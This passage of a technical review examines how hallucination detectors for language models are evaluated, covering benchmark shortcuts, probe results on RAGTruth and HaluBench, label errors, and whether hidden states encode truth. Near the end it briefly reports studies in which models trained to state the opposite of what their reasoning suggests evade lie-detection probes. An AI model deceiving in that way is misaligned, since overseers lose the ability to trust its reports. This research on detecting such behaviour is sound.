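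Hussain and Kantarcioglu have better evidence from their detector, DRIFT, a linear probe that reads the differences between hidden states at four layers. Its AUROC on HaluEval was 0.96 on the supplied answers and 0.62 on answers the model wrote itself. The mean shift from Lee's team similarly failed on generated answers.

A single answer can also contain clues. Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, fine-tuned Mistral 7B to read a document, a question and one answer, and to judge whether the answer was a hallucination. They measured F1, which combines precision P and recall R into one number:

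F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

The classifier's F1 was 0.996 on HaluEval, 0.671 on RAGTruth's question-answering part and 0.663 on TRIVIA+, the paper's own collection of natural errors. Part of this gap comes from the base rates. Half of the HaluEval answers are false, so flagging every answer would give an F1 of 0.67. In RAGTruth's question-answering test set, 18% of responses contain a hallucination, so flagging every response would give 0.30. HaluEval also has far more training examples. But a score of 0.996 suggests that answers written to be false have a recognisable style. Length may be part of that style, since ChatGPT wrote the false answers under instructions that allowed each to be about five words longer than the right one.

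The same concern applies to HaluBench, where Hussain and Kantarcioglu got their most encouraging results. DRIFT and SAPLMA, the early probe from Azaria and Mitchell, both scored 0.91 there on Llama 3.3 70B. Ravi and colleagues, who built HaluBench, report that ChatGPT or GPT-4o wrote most of its false answers on request, whereas Hussain and Kantarcioglu describe the benchmark as answers that models generated freely and an automatic judge labelled. TxtEmb also scored 0.77 on HaluBench, although elsewhere the paper puts it at about 0.50. The best detector did about as well with 20 training examples as with 400, as one would expect if the false answers differed from the true ones in a simple way. The 0.91 may partly reflect real detection, but it isn't safe to expect the same score on natural errors.

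### Task type as a shortcut

RAGTruth's errors are not planted, but a detector can still score well by recognising the task instead of the hallucinations. Across the benchmark's six models, 69% of data-to-text responses contain a hallucination, compared with about 30% for the other two tasks.

*Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues, 2025) tested a rule that flags every data-to-text response and nothing else. The test set has 450 responses from Llama 2 7B. Of its 150 data-to-text responses, 123 contain a hallucination, as do 103 of the other 300. The rule's recall is 123 out of 226, or 54%, and its false positive rate is 27 out of 224, or 12%. The AUROC of a yes-or-no rule is the average of its recall and one minus its false positive rate, so this rule's AUROC is 0.712.

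The published scores for established detectors on the same model were hardly better: 0.704 for SAPLMA, 0.714 for semantic entropy probes and 0.746 for the better version of ReDeEP. ReDeEP estimates how far a response draws on the document and how far on the model's stored associations. When Dubanowska's team ran two of these detectors themselves and separated the tasks, most of the apparent skill disappeared:

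| AUROC, Llama 2 7B | Data-to-text | Question answering | Summarization | All tasks together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag all data-to-text | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.712 |
| ReDeEP | 0.395 | 0.636 | 0.577 | 0.732 |
| SAPLMA | 0.548 | 0.570 | 0.596 | 0.749 |

The overall AUROC can exceed the AUROC for each of the three tasks because it compares every hallucination with every correct response, including those from other tasks. A detector can rank a hallucinated restaurant description above a correct news summary just because it gives restaurant descriptions higher scores.

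Probes could easily learn to recognize the data-to-text prompts, which contain JSON data. A linear probe on one hidden state of Llama 2 7B identified these prompts perfectly. This doesn't prove that ReDeEP or SAPLMA uses the format, but given their scores on each task, there are few other explanations for their overall results. The problem is pooling the tasks, not the dataset itself, since Niu and colleagues reported their own results by task.

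### Probing a model that only reads the response

A more recent detector, from *Grounding Probes* (Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski, 2026), does much better within each task. Rathmayr and colleagues give the documents, the question and the finished response to a second model, the observer, and probe its hidden states without having it generate any text. Because this doesn't require access to the model that wrote the response, one probe can check text from any model, including commercial ones whose hidden states are not available.

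The probe averages the observer's hidden states from a layer near the middle over all response tokens. It then compresses this average to the 512 combinations of numbers that vary most across the training data, and fits a logistic regression. The compression limits how much the probe can memorise. Without it, a probe on the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 scored 0.9995 on its training data and 0.801 on the test data. Compression raised the test score to 0.894. Using a stronger penalty on large weights instead of compression worked equally well.

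Rathmayr's team trained on 15,090 RAGTruth responses and tested on the other 2,700, the same division that *LUMINA* (2025), another detector for document-based answers, describes. They tried four observers with 3 to 14 billion parameters:

| Responses tested | AUROC across the four observers |
|---|---|
| Data-to-text | 0.861 to 0.880 |
| Question answering | 0.858 to 0.870 |
| Summarization | 0.770 to 0.838 |
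| All together | 0.879 to 0.894 |

On this test set, the rule that flags every data-to-text response would score about 0.72. The probe also benefits from the differences between tasks, but only a little. The best observer scored 0.894 on all responses together and averaged 0.859 when the three tasks were scored separately.

A probe could also score well by identifying which model wrote a response, because hallucination rates ranged from 9% for GPT-4 to 56% for Mistral 7B. Scoring each model's responses separately gave an average of 0.857. However, a probe can still use differences between models when scored by task, and differences between tasks when scored by model. Scores for each combination of task and model would be more convincing, but noisy, with 150 responses in each.

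Response length explains less of the probe's score. Ranking responses by length alone gave a score of 0.664, but comparing only responses of similar length lowered the probe's score only slightly, from 0.894 to 0.881.

Pooling responses from different models can also reverse a comparison between detectors. The Grounding Probe's pooled score of 0.894 is higher than LUMINA's published score of 0.857, but LUMINA's comes from GPT-4 and ChatGPT responses scored separately. On those two models, the probe averaged 0.818. Unlike LUMINA, the probe doesn't need access to the model that wrote the response.

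Rathmayr's team also asked each observer directly whether any part of the response was unsupported, and used its probability of answering "yes" as the score. The AUROC was between 0.418 and 0.728, at least 0.166 below the probe's on the same observer. Both methods take one pass through the same model. The observers' hidden states evidently contained information about unsupported statements that their answers did not reflect.

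The size of this gap is uncertain because the team used the same prompt for every model. Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.418, worse than guessing, which suggests that the prompt did not suit it. Stronger models can also be much better judges. In tests by Chen and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a carefully written prompt had an F1 of 0.617 on the question-answering part of RAGTruth, not far below the 0.671 of their fine-tuned classifier. A developer who can afford to call a strong model on every response should include it in the comparison.

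### The disagreement over RAGTruth

Hussain and Kantarcioglu reached almost the opposite conclusion about RAGTruth. They report that every method they tried scored between 0.43 and 0.57, and call the dataset an unsolved problem for detectors that use hidden states. However, in their detailed results, one probe, which measures how much hidden states vary across ten sampled answers, scored 0.78, and another method scored 0.39. The two probes that did best on HaluBench were still at chance on RAGTruth, with 0.47 for DRIFT and 0.46 for SAPLMA.

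| | Hussain and Kantarcioglu | Rathmayr and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Training responses | 400 | 15,090 |
| Test responses | 100 | 2,700 |
| Model probed | Llama 3.3 70B | Four observers, 3 to 14 billion parameters |
| Tokens read | Average over the response (DRIFT), last token (SAPLMA) | Average over the response |
| Layers | 60% to 85% of the way through (DRIFT) | 50% to 58% of the way through |
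| Number format | 4-bit | 16-bit |
| AUROC | 0.46 to 0.47 | 0.879 to 0.894 |

The small test set explains the spread of the low scores. Hussain and Kantarcioglu's 500 responses split 153 to 347 between the two labels, so a test set of 100 would have about 31 of one and 69 of the other. On a test set like that, a detector that guesses would get an AUROC between 0.38 and 0.62 in 95% of tests. But a detector with a true AUROC of 0.88 would almost never score as low as 0.47 by chance.

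Training size is a more plausible explanation for the gap. DRIFT uses 49,164 numbers per response but was trained on only 400 responses, and scores on RAGTruth were still unstable at that size. Rathmayr's team chose their layers using cross-validation on 5,000 responses, which gave scores between 0.733 and 0.803, well below their final scores. Nobody has trained a Grounding Probe on 400 responses, so it is unknown how much of the gap training size explains.

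Rathmayr's team did test the choice of tokens and layer. Reading only the second-last token of the response reduced the score by 0.10 to 0.12 compared with averaging. This may have lowered SAPLMA's score, but it can't explain DRIFT's result, because DRIFT averages. Reading the final layer instead of the best one reduced the score by 0.05 to 0.08, but DRIFT did not use layers that late.

Storing a model's weights in 4 bits instead of 16, called quantisation, saves memory but slightly changes the hidden states. Rathmayr's team accidentally fitted probes in one format and ran them in another, which lowered their scores by 0.02 to 0.16. Hussain and Kantarcioglu appear to have used 4-bit weights throughout, and they scored 0.91 on HaluBench with the same set-up. Comparing the two formats on RAGTruth would settle whether the format affects scores there, but neither team did this.

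The mix of tasks may also differ. Hussain and Kantarcioglu describe their sample as news and question answering, and 153 out of 500 is close to the hallucination rate for those tasks. If they left out data-to-text, their detectors could not use the task shortcut. But this omission would not explain a score near 0.5, because the Grounding Probes scored at least 0.77 on each of the two remaining tasks.

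A more serious problem could be that the labels don't match the responses being tested. RAGTruth's annotators labelled responses by six models from 2023, none of which is among the twelve that Hussain and Kantarcioglu tested. Hussain and Kantarcioglu's paper describes RAGTruth as a test in which the model responds freely. If Llama 3.3 70B wrote new responses but the old labels were kept, nearly any detector would score about 0.5, because the labels would belong to different text. If Llama instead read the original responses, it acted as an observer, much as in *Grounding Probes*, and the gap is harder to explain. Rerunning the test on the original responses would show whether mismatched labels caused the gap.

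A third study is evidence against a general failure on RAGTruth. In *OpenHalDet*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2026) had four models of 3 to 14 billion parameters write new responses to RAGTruth prompts, and GPT-4o-mini labelled the responses. Their version of SAPLMA, which averages over the response, scored between 0.70 and 0.78. MIND, a method that trains on hidden states without human labels, scored between 0.63 and 0.84. These scores may partly reflect the task shortcut, and some are no higher than the score from flagging every data-to-text response. But they are well above the 0.46 and 0.51 that Hussain and Kantarcioglu report for the same two methods.

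On balance, *Grounding Probes* has the stronger evidence. Its test set is 27 times larger, its scores hold up within each task, and its individual predictions are public. Hussain and Kantarcioglu also report conflicting AUROCs for DRIFT on the same medical questions, 0.55 in their main results and 0.89 in their verification results. However, the success of *Grounding Probes* on RAGTruth comes from one team and one set of annotators, and it applies to probes on observer models. It is still unknown how well a probe on the writing model's own hidden states would do with the same training data.

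### Errors in automatic labels

Human labels like RAGTruth's are expensive, so many studies label answers automatically. The cheapest way is to compare each answer with a reference answer word by word. If the reference is "U.S. Highway 60", a strict comparison would reject the correct answer "US 60", while a lenient one might accept the wrong answer "U.S. Highway 70" because most of the words match.

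Chen's team encountered the first kind of failure while building TRIVIA+. To find likely errors, they picked questions on which a large commercial model's answer shared almost no words with the reference answer, then collected answers from two more models. Annotators checked all the answers against the source documents, not the reference answers, and found hallucinations in only 35%. This is therefore not an exact error rate for word matching, but it suggests that many answers with little overlap are fine.

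Labels from word matching also seem to make poor training data for document-based tasks. Rathmayr's team trained probes on at least 100,000 trivia-style answers, labelled by word overlap and without any documents. On RAGTruth these probes scored between 0.642 and 0.723, far below probes trained on 15,090 human labels. The missing documents and several other differences contributed to this gap, so it is unknown how much the matching errors alone lowered the scores.

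A language model can compare the meanings of answers instead of their words, and it can be fairly accurate when trained for the task. Lin and colleagues fine-tuned a version of GPT-3 to judge TruthfulQA answers, and it agreed with human judgements 90% to 96% of the time on answers from models it had not seen in training. Judging is harder with longer documents. On TRIVIA+, Chen's team found that a leading commercial model's labels matched the human labels only 74.9% of the time.

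Labelling errors can raise a detector's score as well as lower it. One of Chen's detectors was a language model given a judging prompt and three worked examples. Its F1 was 0.692 against human labels but 0.929 against labels from a similarly prompted model, because the two models made many of the same mistakes. The fine-tuned classifier's F1 rose less, from 0.663 to 0.708. When Chen's team flipped 15% of the human labels at random, the prompted detector's F1 fell to 0.613. Automatic labels can therefore change the ranking of detectors, and they inflate the scores of those that resemble the labelling model.

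### Checks for a reported score

1. Find out who wrote the false statements. Errors that models made unprompted are the closest to those a detector will meet in use.
2. Train a text-only classifier on exactly the input that the detector receives, without the reference answer. If the detector leads by less than 0.05, the margin that Hussain and Kantarcioglu use, its score is little evidence of a signal in the hidden states.
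3. Score some trivial rules, such as ranking by length or flagging one type of task.
4. Calculate AUROC separately for each task and each model that wrote responses, and for each combination if there is enough data.
5. Count the hallucinations in the test set. With only about 30, differences of 0.1 between detectors can easily be chance.
6. Have people check a sample of the labels, especially if a language model produced them and the detector is also a prompted language model.
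7. Compare the detector with a linear probe whose penalty has been tuned, and with a strong model that simply judges the answer.
8. Test it on a dataset that played no part in training or tuning, as Dubanowska and colleagues recommend.
9. Ask how many versions the researchers tried on the test set. Rathmayr's team scored about 944 configurations on theirs and estimated that picking the best of 84 combinations raised the AUROC by only 0.002. On a test set of 100 responses, the same search could add much more.

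## Which factual errors a detector can and cannot see

A detector can pass all of these checks and still miss most errors of one kind. Which kind it misses depends on what its signal reflects, and researchers disagree about that. Some think a model's hidden states contain information about whether its answer is true. Others think they mostly reflect how the model produced the answer, so a false answer and a true one produced in the same way will have similar hidden states.

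### The case that models encode more than they say

Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, argue for the first view. They think earlier researchers underestimated the signal because they probed the wrong token. If a model writes "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city", a typical detector reads the last token or averages over the whole answer. Orgad's team read the hidden state at "Hartford", the part that decides whether the answer is correct, and used a language model to locate it. They tested four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on ten datasets. The table shows the AUROC for Mistral 7B Instruct on trivia, on sentences designed to expose gender stereotypes, and on mathematics:

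| What the detector reads | Trivia | Stereotypes | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output scores of the answer's tokens | 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.71 |
| Hidden state at the end of the question | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.72 |
| Hidden state at the last token written | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| Hidden state at the answer itself | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.92 |

Orgad's team then sampled 30 answers to each trivia question and picked the one the probe scored as most likely to be correct. This raised accuracy by 30 to 40 percentage points on some groups of questions. The gains were large where the model usually gave one particular wrong answer but produced the correct one at least once, where right and wrong answers were about equally common, and where the answers scattered widely. The team concluded that a model can encode the correct answer and still repeatedly give a wrong one. They suggest that training a model to predict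 likely text may favour a common answer over a true one.

This is the best evidence for the first view, because the probe had to choose between answers to the same question. It couldn't succeed just by recognising difficult questions or obscure subjects. But the method can't help when none of the 30 answers is correct.

In another experiment, they trained probes to predict, from a single answer, how the 30 samples would be distributed. The probes identified questions with more than ten different answers with an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.90 across the four models. For questions where the model gave the same wrong answer at least half the time, the AUROC was only 0.59 to 0.67. The test measured how well the probes identified the type of question, not whether they could tell if an answer was correct. Still, the results suggest that repeated errors produce a weaker internal signal than scattered ones.

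Orgad's team also doubt that the signal represents truth in general. When they trained a probe on one dataset and tested it on another, it rarely beat the output scores, except when the two tasks required similar skills. They conclude that models have separate signals for different skills.

### Blocking the path from the name to the answer

Cheang and colleagues argue for the second view, that hidden states mainly show whether a model is drawing on stored associations. They build on an account by Mor Geva and colleagues of how a model completes a prompt like "Barack Obama was born in the city of". In the early layers, the hidden states at Obama's name gather information associated with him. In the middle layers, some of this information is carried to the last token of the prompt by attention, a mechanism that passes information between tokens. The later layers then turn it into a prediction.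 This process has no separate step for checking the answer, so it can produce the wrong answer, "Chicago", in the same way as the right one, "Honolulu".

To measure how much an answer depends on the name, Cheang's team ran each prompt with and without attention from the name to the last token. They compared the two sets of next-token probabilities, P and Q, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

JS(P, Q) = ½ D(P, M) + ½ D(Q, M)

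Here M is the average of P and Q, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the same measure Obeso's team used to keep their adapters from changing the model's text. The result ranges from 0, when blocking changes nothing, to ln 2, about 0.69.

Suppose the model gives Chicago a probability of 60%, Honolulu 30% and all other tokens together 10%. With the name blocked, these become 5%, 5% and 90%. Treating the other tokens as one group, the divergence is 0.37, so the prediction depended heavily on the name. For the unknown Brenda Johnston, Portland might fall only from 10% to 8%. The divergence would then be below 0.001, because Portland is a plausible birthplace for almost anyone.

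The prompts asked for people's fathers, mothers, spouses and dates of birth. The threshold for a wrong association was the average divergence for correct answers.

They then trained separate detectors for the two kinds of error, using 1,000 errors and 1,000 correct answers each time. The results for Llama 3 8B were:

| What the detector reads | AUROC, errors without a strong association | AUROC, errors with a strong association |
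|---|---|---|
| Hidden states at the name | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| Attention from the last token to the name | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| Hidden state at the last token | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Wikipedia page views of the person | 0.87 | 0.48 |

Page views (last row) did nearly as well as the probes on errors without a strong association, even though they contain no information about what happened inside the model. Much of a probe's success on such errors could therefore come from detecting that the model has little information about the person.

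The hidden states fit this explanation. At layer 25, the last-token states for errors without a strong association were still similar to one another, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.5. Little information about the person had reached them, so they mostly reflected the wording that the prompts shared. The similarity was about 0.2 for both correct answers and wrong associations, and these two groups overlapped almost completely.

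Comparing the meanings of five sampled answers didn't solve the problem either. A detector that did this scored 0.84 on errors without a strong association and 0.62 on errors with one. At a fixed threshold, one detector caught 87% of the errors without a strong association and wrongly flagged 8% of correct answers. For errors with a strong association, it caught 60% and wrongly flagged 32% of correct answers.

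This result follows partly from how Cheang's team defined wrong associations. They required a strong dependence on the name, which correct answers also tend to have, so a detector that measures this dependence was bound to do badly. The team also disrupted the hidden states at the name and at the last token, and again found similar effects for correct answers and wrong associations. This supports their claim that the model produces both in the same way, but it doesn't rule out a separate signal of whether an answer is true.

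The wrong associations Cheang studied do seem to leave some trace, since the last-token probe scored 0.69 while the answer's probability scored 0.49. A better probe might find more, because this one read only the final layer, apparently at the point where the model predicts the answer. Orgad's team usually got their best results from middle to later layers, at the answer itself. Running their probe on the same wrong associations would show how much the choice of layer and token matters.

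### How many errors are hard to see

Wrong associations made up 16% of the errors in Cheang's experiment. The share was much higher for well-known people. The team divided the subjects into three groups by monthly Wikipedia page views, and the figures for the lowest and highest groups show the difference:

| Subjects | Correct | Wrong, strong association | Wrong, no strong association | Share of errors with a strong association |
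|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least viewed | 5% | 1% | 94% | 1% |
| Most viewed | 52% | 14% | 34% | 29% |
| All | 29% | 11% | 60% | 16% |

A detector that removed every error without a strong association, and nothing else, would lower the share of remaining answers that are wrong from 71% to 29% over all subjects, and from 48% to 21% for the most-viewed subjects. That is a large improvement, but the detector would flag none of the errors that remain.

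A single AUROC can hide this. If one probe matched both last-token scores in the earlier table, its overall AUROC would be 0.84 × 0.93 + 0.16 × 0.69, or about 0.89, which looks good even though the probe would be weak on one error in six. One probe is unlikely to match both scores. When Cheang's team trained detectors on a mixture of the two kinds of error, performance on errors without a strong association dropped from about 0.9 to about 0.8.

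The 16% depends on a cut-off set at the average for correct answers, and a lower cut-off would count more errors as wrong associations. It also comes from a small model that got most of the prompts wrong. A stronger model has fewer gaps in its stored information, so wrong associations could make up a larger share of its errors. The figures for well-known people suggest this, although differences in popularity within one model are only a rough stand-in for differences between models.

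### Training a model to refuse

If the two kinds of error look different inside a model, training it to refuse should work better for one than for the other. Cheang's team tested this by fine-tuning Llama 3 8B on 1,000 correct answers, left unchanged, and 1,000 errors without a strong association, each replaced with a refusal. On new prompts, the model refused 82% of the questions that had produced this kind of error. When the team trained it on errors based on wrong associations instead, it refused only 33% of the questions that had produced those errors.

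The first model also refused 28% of the questions that the original model had answered with a wrong association, but it refused 29.5% of those the original model had answered correctly. So the training made it more likely to refuse in general, without enabling it to tell wrong associations from correct answers.

At these rates, the model would give about 2,470 correct answers to the original 12,293 prompts, down from 3,506, and about 2,340 wrong ones, down from 8,787. The share of its answers that are wrong would fall from 71% to 49%. However, wrong associations would make up 43% of its errors instead of 16%, so the remaining errors would be harder to catch with another detector of the same kind.

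### Accuracy near the training data, consistency elsewhere

One possible solution is to train a model directly to predict when it is right. Yax and colleagues did this with ten open models, using adapters and a linear probe. Before the model answered a multiple-choice question, the probe was trained to predict the probability that the original model would assign to the correct option. The questions covered science, medicine and arithmetic, and the test questions came from categories absent from the training data.

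The predictions had an average correlation of 0.73 with true accuracy, whereas the untrained models' stated confidence had almost none. The team then asked what the probes had learned. They compared the predictions with output consistency, which they define as

C = 1 − H / ln M, where H = −Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ

Here M is the number of options and pᵢ is the probability that the model gives to option i. C is 0 if all options are equally likely and 1 if the model puts all its probability on one of them.

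Suppose a model is asked where Obama was born, and the options are Chicago, Honolulu, New York and Los Angeles. If it gives Chicago 97% and each other city 1%, the entropy H is 0.168. Dividing by ln 4 gives 0.12, so the consistency is 0.88. The accuracy is only 0.01, the probability on Honolulu. If Honolulu had the 97% instead, the accuracy would be 0.97 and the consistency would still be 0.88. A probe that has learned to predict consistency would give the same confidence in both cases.

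Which of the two a probe followed depended on how close the test questions were to the training data. For Qwen3.5 9B, the correlations were:

| Training and test questions | Correlation with accuracy | Correlation with consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 0.99 | 0.84 |
| Medicine | 0.81 | 0.94 |

The arithmetic test problems fell between easier and harder types in the training data, so they closely resembled problems the probe had already seen. The medical test questions came from subjects separate from those in the training data, such as ophthalmology. The probe often gave high scores to medical questions that the model reliably got wrong. It never predicted an accuracy below 25%, the chance level for four options, although the true accuracy was often lower.

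The other models showed the same general pattern. Those trained on arithmetic made predictions that tracked accuracy on arithmetic questions, but tracked consistency on science or medicine questions. Across individual questions, the predictions also shifted from tracking accuracy towards tracking consistency as the questions became less like the training data, although the relationship was loose (a correlation of 0.49).

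Yax's team suggest that near the training data, a probe learns which topics the model is bad at. This doesn't help on unfamiliar topics, where the probe instead relies on how strongly the model favours one option. A probe in the middle of the network still tracked consistency but mostly stopped tracking accuracy. The team conclude that errors a model makes very consistently may not be detectable from its internal signals.

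That conclusion goes further than their data, which come from small models answering multiple-choice questions without working through them. But it agrees with the results from Cheang's team, who used different questions and a different method. It also gives anyone building a detector a reason to collect labelled errors from the domain where the detector will run. Those examples may help the detector catch some reliably wrong answers, but they are unlikely to help with very different questions.

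### Errors on questions the model can answer

A model may reliably give a wrong answer because it has never stored the right one, or because something about the prompt brings out the wrong one. Simhi and colleagues separate these cases in *HACK*, which classifies errors by knowledge and certainty:

| | High certainty | Low certainty |
|---|---|---|
| The model has the correct answer | Certainty misalignment | Hesitation |
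| The model lacks the correct answer | Uninformed guess | Informed hedging |

Six answers to a direct prompt determined where each question fell on the knowledge axis. The model counted as having the answer if all six were correct and as lacking it if none were. Few questions fell in between. When the questions the model could answer were repeated under other prompts, 4% to 14% of the answers became wrong. For example, Llama 3.1 8B first gave the polar bear as the national animal of Greenland, but gave the Arctic fox after an instruction to be truthful and meticulously accurate.

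The team also checked this division by shifting the model's hidden states towards those behind correct answers. On trivia, this corrected 13% to 21% of errors on questions the model could answer, but only 5% to 7% of errors on the rest. The small effect on the second group suggests that the labels are mostly right.

The team measured certainty by the probability of the first token, its lead over the second most likely token, and semantic entropy. Depending on the model, the questions and the measure, 9% to 43% of the errors on answerable questions had high certainty. These high-certainty errors are a small part of all errors. Mistral 7B could answer 65% of the trivia questions and got about 5% of those wrong under realistic prompts, or 3% of all the questions. It had no correct answer for another 32%. If 18% of the errors on answerable questions had high certainty, an estimate based on the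 token probabilities, they made up less than 2% of all errors. That figure excludes confident errors on questions the model could not answer.

Methods that abstain when the output looks uncertain did much worse on these confident errors than on errors in general. Linear probes did almost as well on confident errors as on others, and giving confident errors more weight in the probes' training data improved the result. Hidden states can therefore reveal some confident errors that output probabilities miss, which is evidence against the strongest version of Cheang's claim.

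The two results may concern different errors. Simhi's team studied questions that the model could answer under another prompt, and the large gains in Orgad's experiment also required the correct answer to appear among the samples. In both cases, the model had the right answer available, and its hidden states may show some conflict between the right and wrong answers. For example, a probe might detect a conflict if a model has stored both "Honolulu" and "Chicago" as Obama's birthplace, but there is none to detect if the model has only ever linked Obama with Chicago.

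Cheang's team did not separate wrong associations in this way. Their AUROC of 0.69 could be an average over some errors that are fairly easy to detect and others that are nearly undetectable. Asking the model each question six times, as Simhi's team did, would be a simple way to find out.

### Truth and the things that go along with it

The dispute is a special case of the objection in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) that a truth probe could learn something that merely correlates with truth in its training data. The paper compares the probe to a program that learns to tell cows from camels using photographs in which every cow stands on grass and every camel on sand. The program can score perfectly on these photographs using only the ground, but it would then misclassify a cow on a beach as a camel.

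When rebuilt for a Llama model with about 30 billion parameters, Azaria and Mitchell's probe, SAPLMA, judged 81% to 83% of simple scientific statements correctly, depending on the layer. On negated versions, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", its accuracy was 37% to 41%, worse than guessing, as would be expected if the probe partly ignored the "not". Adding the original scientific statements and some negated statements about companies to the training data raised this accuracy only to between 53% and 60%.

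Levinstein and Herrmann accept that more varied training data can fix a particular failure like this one, but they think the problem will return in other forms. Researchers can only train a probe on statements they can label with confidence, and these tend to be widely accepted and easy to look up as well as true. A probe that detects "true and commonly believed" or "accepted by scientists" could score as well on them as one that detects truth. Cheang's results suggest that a probe might instead detect "supported by a strong association", which matches truth except when the association is wrong.

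One way to avoid the labels is to look for logical consistency instead. A method called contrast-consistent search gives a probe a statement and its negation, and trains it to reduce

L = (1 − p₊ − p₋)² + min(p₊, p₋)²

where p₊ and p₋ are its scores for the two. The first term rewards scores that add up to 1, and the second pushes one of them towards 0. Levinstein and Herrmann got the loss close to zero on simple statements, but accuracy was only 50% to 57%. On two of the three layers they examined, the probes had mostly learned to recognise which sentence contained a negation. Even without this shortcut, consistency would not be enough, because "true and commonly believed" satisfies the same condition: a statement either has that property or it doesn't.

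A stronger reply is to intervene in the model. If changing the supposed truth signal changes the model's answers in the expected way, the signal is more than a by-product. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) describes an experiment of this kind by Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark, who altered the hidden states along a candidate truth direction and observed whether the model still correctly labelled statements as true or false.

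Herrmann and Levinstein set four conditions for treating a signal as something like a belief. The model should use the signal, and the signal should be accurate, give coherent results when someone rephrases or combines statements, and work the same way across subjects. Current evidence is weakest for the last condition. Marks and Tegmark found that the truth direction can differ even between positive and negative statements about cities, and Orgad's probes transferred poorly between skills.

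The two philosophers reject the broader argument that a language model can't represent truth because it only predicts the next token. They reply that tracking the truth could help a model predict text, just as it helped humans survive even though evolution selected for reproduction. They think experiments are needed to determine whether a given model tracks the truth.

In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026), von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues collected 8,916 responses from three models playing characters with false beliefs, such as a conspiracy theorist. Many of the eight lie-detection probes they tested failed, especially when the correct and incorrect answers came from the same character, because a probe then can't score well just by recognising the role.

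*Did you lie?* (Cooney, 2026) tested detectors on 13 models trained to state the opposite of what their written reasoning suggested they believed. Detectors that used hidden states or output probabilities did much worse on these models than on models prompted to lie. Cooney concludes that current lie detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes. A model can make a factual error without lying, so these results don't directly measure how well a probe catches hallucinations, but they show that a probe can work in one setting and stop tracking truth in another.

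Even in principle, no probe can be right about every sentence. *Truth is not a direction* (Jansma, 2026) gives the example "The truth probe's score for this sentence evaluates to FALSE." If the probe scores this sentence as true, the sentence is false, and if the probe scores it as false, the sentence is true. This limit hardly matters for a detector that checks names and dates.

For that purpose, a detector doesn't have to represent truth. One that responds to missing associations can catch an invented birthday, but it can't be expected to catch a popular misconception. Cheang's team recommend reporting results separately for errors with and without a strong association, which requires access to the model's attention. Someone without that access could ask each test question several times and report a separate AUROC for the errors that recur. This won't divide the errors in exactly the same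 way, but a much lower AUROC on the recurring errors would be a clear warning that the detector may miss errors with a strong association.

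## Testing a detector on new domains and other models

A company might train a detector on trivia answers from one model and then use it to check medical advice from another. This would change the subject, the length of the answers, the type of task and the model that wrote them. Published tests often change several of these together, and sometimes the labelling method too, so a drop in AUROC doesn't show which change caused it. *Mycelium* (2026), a meta-study of hallucination detection, warns that more supervision often improves accuracy on familiar data but makes a detector less portable.

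### Answer length

Obeso and colleagues trained some linear probes only on long LongFact answers and others only on short TriviaQA answers, all from Llama 3.1 8B, and tested both kinds on both datasets. On short answers, the probes trained on long ones scored less than 0.05 below those trained on short ones. On long answers, the probes trained on short ones scored about 0.10 below those trained on long ones. Training on more short answers improved them, but the gap remained at every training size.

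Long answers contain names and dates like those in trivia answers, along with many other kinds of detail that trivia answers mostly lack. The two datasets also differ in their questions and labelling methods, so length may not explain the whole gap. Still, a developer who can afford to label only one set should probably choose long answers, even though they cost more to label.

### Subject matter

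Obeso's team also tested their main probes on two datasets that they had kept out of training: HealthBench, which contains health questions, and MATH, which contains mathematics problems. The table compares AUROC for linear probes and semantic entropy on two Llama models:

| Test set | Probe, 8B | Probe, 70B | Semantic entropy, 8B | Semantic entropy, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact | 0.854 | 0.867 | 0.719 | 0.714 |
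| HealthBench | 0.856 | 0.873 | 0.654 | 0.604 |
| MATH | 0.845 | 0.864 | 0.852 | 0.793 |

The probes did as well on HealthBench as on LongFact. However, medicine was one of the subjects in the training prompts, and the same labelling method produced both sets of labels. The result shows that the probes work on new health questions, but it is weaker evidence that they work on subjects missing from the training data.

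In *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, Vaddi and Vaddi (2026) ran a harder test of transfer between domains. Their classifiers predicted errors from the activity of a small subset of a model's neurons, the individual units in its layers. They trained each classifier on one of six domains (trivia, law, finance, science, moral judgement or computer code) and tested it on all six. They used five models of 3 to 8 billion parameters, which gave 180 combinations of model, training domain and test domain.

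The average AUROC fell from 0.783 within a domain to 0.563 across domains. Since guessing scores 0.5, the classifiers lost 78% of their advantage over guessing. Vaddi and Vaddi describe the drop of 0.220 as a loss of about 28% of discriminative power, which measures it from zero instead of 0.5. The drop was between 0.16 and 0.29 for every model. Code classifiers scored only 0.585 even on code, but leaving code out gives a similar drop, from 0.82 within a domain to 0.59 across domains.

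These domains differ in task as well as subject. The finance task was to classify the sentiment of sentences, and the code task was to find security flaws, so a "hallucination" in either was a wrong classification. Transfer worked best from law to science (0.698) and from science to law (0.722). Vaddi and Vaddi suggest that this is because both subjects need structured reasoning. A simpler explanation is that both datasets consist of multiple-choice questions.

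Some classifiers ranked answers backwards. On one model, a classifier trained on code scored 0.21 on moral judgement. Vaddi and Vaddi interpret this as interference between different hallucination mechanisms, but the classifier may just have learned which answer the model gave. If most errors on code were a wrong "yes" and most errors on moral questions were a wrong "no", it would rank the moral answers backwards. Some test sets also had as few as 26 answers. If half of those were wrong, a detector that guesses at random would score between 0.27 and 0.73 in 95% of tests, so the average drop is much better evidence than the result for any single pair of training and test domains.

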